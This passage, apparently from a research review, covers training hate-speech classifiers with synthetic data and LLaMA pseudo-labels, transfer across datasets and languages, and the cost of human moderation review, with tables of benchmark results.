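Synthetic data varies in quality, however. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) trained models to rewrite toxic text politely. Models trained on machine-written insults did up to 30% worse than those trained on human-written ones, which the researchers attribute to a small, repetitive vocabulary of insults. Synthetic data can also make a model lose useful knowledge. Further training on Zhang and colleagues' examples lowered the F1 of the model trained on human labels from 0.908 to 0.846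 on one benchmark, although its average rose slightly.

### Labelling real target posts with a language model

A language model can also label real posts from the target instead of writing new ones. A developer then trains a classifier on these labels, which are called pseudo-labels. Shubeli and colleagues compared pseudo-labels with human labels on three public datasets. Davidson and HatEval contain tweets, and HateXplain contains posts from Twitter and Gab.

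BERT was trained on one dataset and adapted to another using between 2,671 and 5,000 unlabelled posts. An 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model from 2024 scored each post by averaging the probability that it was hateful across ten differently worded questions. BERT then trained on the labels LLaMA assigned with at least 85% confidence, called pseudo-labels. The mixed method added up to 2,000 human labels. BERT remained the classifier for everyday use because it is much cheaper to run than LLaMA.

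| Source → target | No adaptation | BERT's own labels | LLaMA's confident labels | LLaMA itself | Best mix, 2,000 human labels | Human labels to overtake the best label-free method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson → HatEval | 0.704 | 0.635 | 0.771 | 0.799 | 0.871 | 400 |
| HatEval → Davidson | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.967 | 0.945 | 0.972 | 200 |
| Davidson → HateXplain | 0.690 | 0.715 | 0.849 | 0.877 | 0.903 | 800 |
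| HateXplain → Davidson | 0.612 | 0.585 | 0.966 | 0.945 | 0.971 | 200 |
| HatEval → HateXplain | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.844 | 0.877 | 0.899 | 800 |
| HateXplain → HatEval | 0.655 | 0.573 | 0.767 | 0.799 | 0.865 | 600 |
| Average AUC | 0.672 | 0.647 | 0.861 | 0.874 | 0.914 | |

Training BERT on its own labels made it worse on average, probably because it repeated its mistakes. BERT labelled the target posts, trained on the labels it was at least 85% confident in, and repeated this up to six times. On both transfers from HatEval, no post passed the threshold, so nothing changed. A shortcut can produce confident errors, and training on them strengthens the shortcut. In the earlier invented example with mockery, posts with the marker word would just pass the threshold, and self-training would add them all to group A's examples, two-thirds of them mislabelled.

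LLaMA helps because its labels don't depend on the source dataset, but its confident labels were still wrong for 7% of posts in Davidson, 24% in HatEval and 35% in HateXplain. Almost all the errors in HateXplain were harmless posts that LLaMA labeled hateful. AUC can stay high despite such one-sided errors if the truly hateful posts still score highest, but a moderator using the same threshold would see far too many flags.

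### What the human labels added

The next table shows how average AUC grows with the number of human labels. In the last two columns, BERT also trains on labels that LLaMA assigned with high confidence.

| Human labels | Human labels only, random posts | Mixed, random posts | Mixed, posts LLaMA is least sure about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.672 | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| 200 | 0.765 | 0.865 | 0.869 |
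| 1,000 | 0.852 | 0.882 | 0.891 |
| 2,000 | 0.891 | 0.899 | 0.905 |

The pseudo-labels help most when there are few human labels. They add 0.100 at 200 human labels but only 0.008 at 2,000. Choosing which posts to label matters less. Labeling posts on which BERT and LLaMA disagreed exposed more of LLaMA's errors (40%, compared with 26% for random posts), but raised the average AUC at 2,000 labels by only 0.007.

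The 200 to 800 labels needed to overtake the best label-free method are a best case, because they come from whichever mix overtook it first. Randomly chosen posts required 200 to 1,600 labels. Labelling the posts where LLaMA's predictions were least certain matched the best case on all six transfers, so a developer could use that rule alone. The 0.914 is too optimistic because the researchers picked the best mix for each transfer by its test score. The best single rule reached 0.906.

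The test was also easier than real moderation. Shubeli and colleagues removed most of the Davidson tweets that annotators had found offensive but not hateful, and the HateXplain posts whose majority label was "offensive". Offensive but not hateful posts made up about a third of the top-ranked tweets in HateDay. Between 41% and 53% of the remaining test posts were hateful, far more than in a public stream.

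The method did worse in other tests. On HatEval's official test set, LLaMA scored 0.763, while BERT with 2,000 human labels scored 0.657 and 0.683. Those labels came from HatEval's training data, where annotators had labelled tweets with certain hashtags as hateful at different rates. On ToxiGen's machine-written statements, no mix reached LLaMA's score of 0.915.

Adding labels from a weak model can make a classifier worse than training it on human labels alone. A 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.357 on ToxiGen, below guessing. Training on the best mix of its labels and human labels gave a score of 0.550, compared with 0.800 for human labels alone. Testing the model on a small labelled sample would have revealed the problem before training.

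LLaMA's training data may also have included these public datasets. The researchers therefore repeated the ToxiGen test with a model whose training data is public, after removing texts that appeared in that data. This model's labels still raised AUC by 0.054 over 2,000 human labels alone.

Stronger language models, or several models together, may produce better labels. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes classifiers trained on the combined labels of several models. These classifiers matched those trained on human labels and beat the individual models on several measures.

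### A new language or a new definition?

When a classifier fails in another language, the change of dataset may matter more than the change of language. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, trained a multilingual BERT on English tweets and tested it on a second dataset in English, French and Arabic. Macro F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.431 in English, 0.366 in French and 0.254 in Arabic. They attribute the 0.364 lost in English to the change of dataset, and the further losses of 0.065 in French and 0.177 in Arabic to language.

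The dataset effect includes prevalence shift, since 88% of the new English posts counted as offensive. If the error rates had stayed the same, this shift alone would have lowered macro F1 to about 0.6, which accounts for roughly half of the fall. The French and Arabic posts were more evenly divided, which should have raised their scores, so language probably matters more than the subtraction suggests. The labels also changed, because the researchers counted every post not marked purely "normal" as offensive.

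Training on 500 labelled posts from one new language raised macro F1 in that language to 0.510 for English, 0.608 for French and 0.684 for Arabic, but lowered the score on the original tweets by 14 to 36 points. When the researchers mixed old and new posts, the gains were similar and the loss was three to four points, but they used thousands of new labels. A developer can also avoid the loss by keeping the old classifier for the old community.

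Even a closely related definition may need its own labels. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) found that models good at detecting harmful Polish text in general didn't necessarily detect misogyny well. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) worked with disability experts to define harmful images for two communities. With fewer than 100 examples, small models reached F1 scores of 0.48 and 0.59, compared with about 0.9 for general toxicity detection.

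New labels are also less reliable where annotators disagree. In *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (2026), the annotators' agreement rate was 92.5% for comments from the question site Zhihu and 62.5% for those from the forum Tieba. A classifier would therefore learn less from a few hundred Tieba labels than from the same number of Zhihu labels.

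### Abstaining, human review and narrower use

A classifier can leave some cases to human reviewers. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) describes moderation as a choice between allowing a post, flagging it, removing it and sending it to a person, where some errors are worse than others and the number of reviewers is limited.

Suppose a human review counts as a loss of 1, a wrongful removal as 20 and a missed hateful post as 10. If p is the probability that a post is hateful, the expected loss is 20 × (1 − p) for automatic removal and 10 × p for leaving the post up. Expected loss is therefore lowest when posts are removed automatically above p = 0.95, left up below p = 0.10 and reviewed by a person in between.

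These cut-offs work only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate for the new audience. Temperature scaling can correct general overconfidence, but it can't identify individual confident errors like those LLaMA made on HateXplain.

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used 540,000 labelled tweets from the same day as HateDay to estimate what human review would cost. Again, no detector was accurate enough to remove posts automatically, including GPT-5.1, which caught most hate only with very low precision. But half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so moderators could review those first.

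The researchers simulated moderators who start with tweets that look hateful and are spreading fast, and measured exposure by early engagement. Moderators in the numbers Twitter had reported would prevent only 24.5% of exposure to hate, on average across six languages. Preventing 80% would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages studied. For German it would cost about $21 million a year.

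Tonneau and colleagues consider these estimates upper limits because they assumed a slower review process than platforms probably use. The estimates don't include the harm to moderators who read hateful posts all day, which is the subject of *HateBuffer* (2025).

Narrowing what a classifier is used for takes less work, but it solves less of the problem. The newspaper could use its rejected classifier only to help estimate how much abuse it receives, and label a new sample whenever its audience or subjects change. Or a platform could apply a classifier only to explicit abuse. In Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's test, the Wikipedia classifier caught 99% to 100% of the harmful tweets in the most openly profane topic, including the sexist and racist ones it usually missed. But only 8% of the hateful tweets fell under that topic, so the platform would need another way to find the rest. It would also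 need someone to check the flagged tweets, because the classifier wrongly flagged 74% of the few harmless tweets in the topic.
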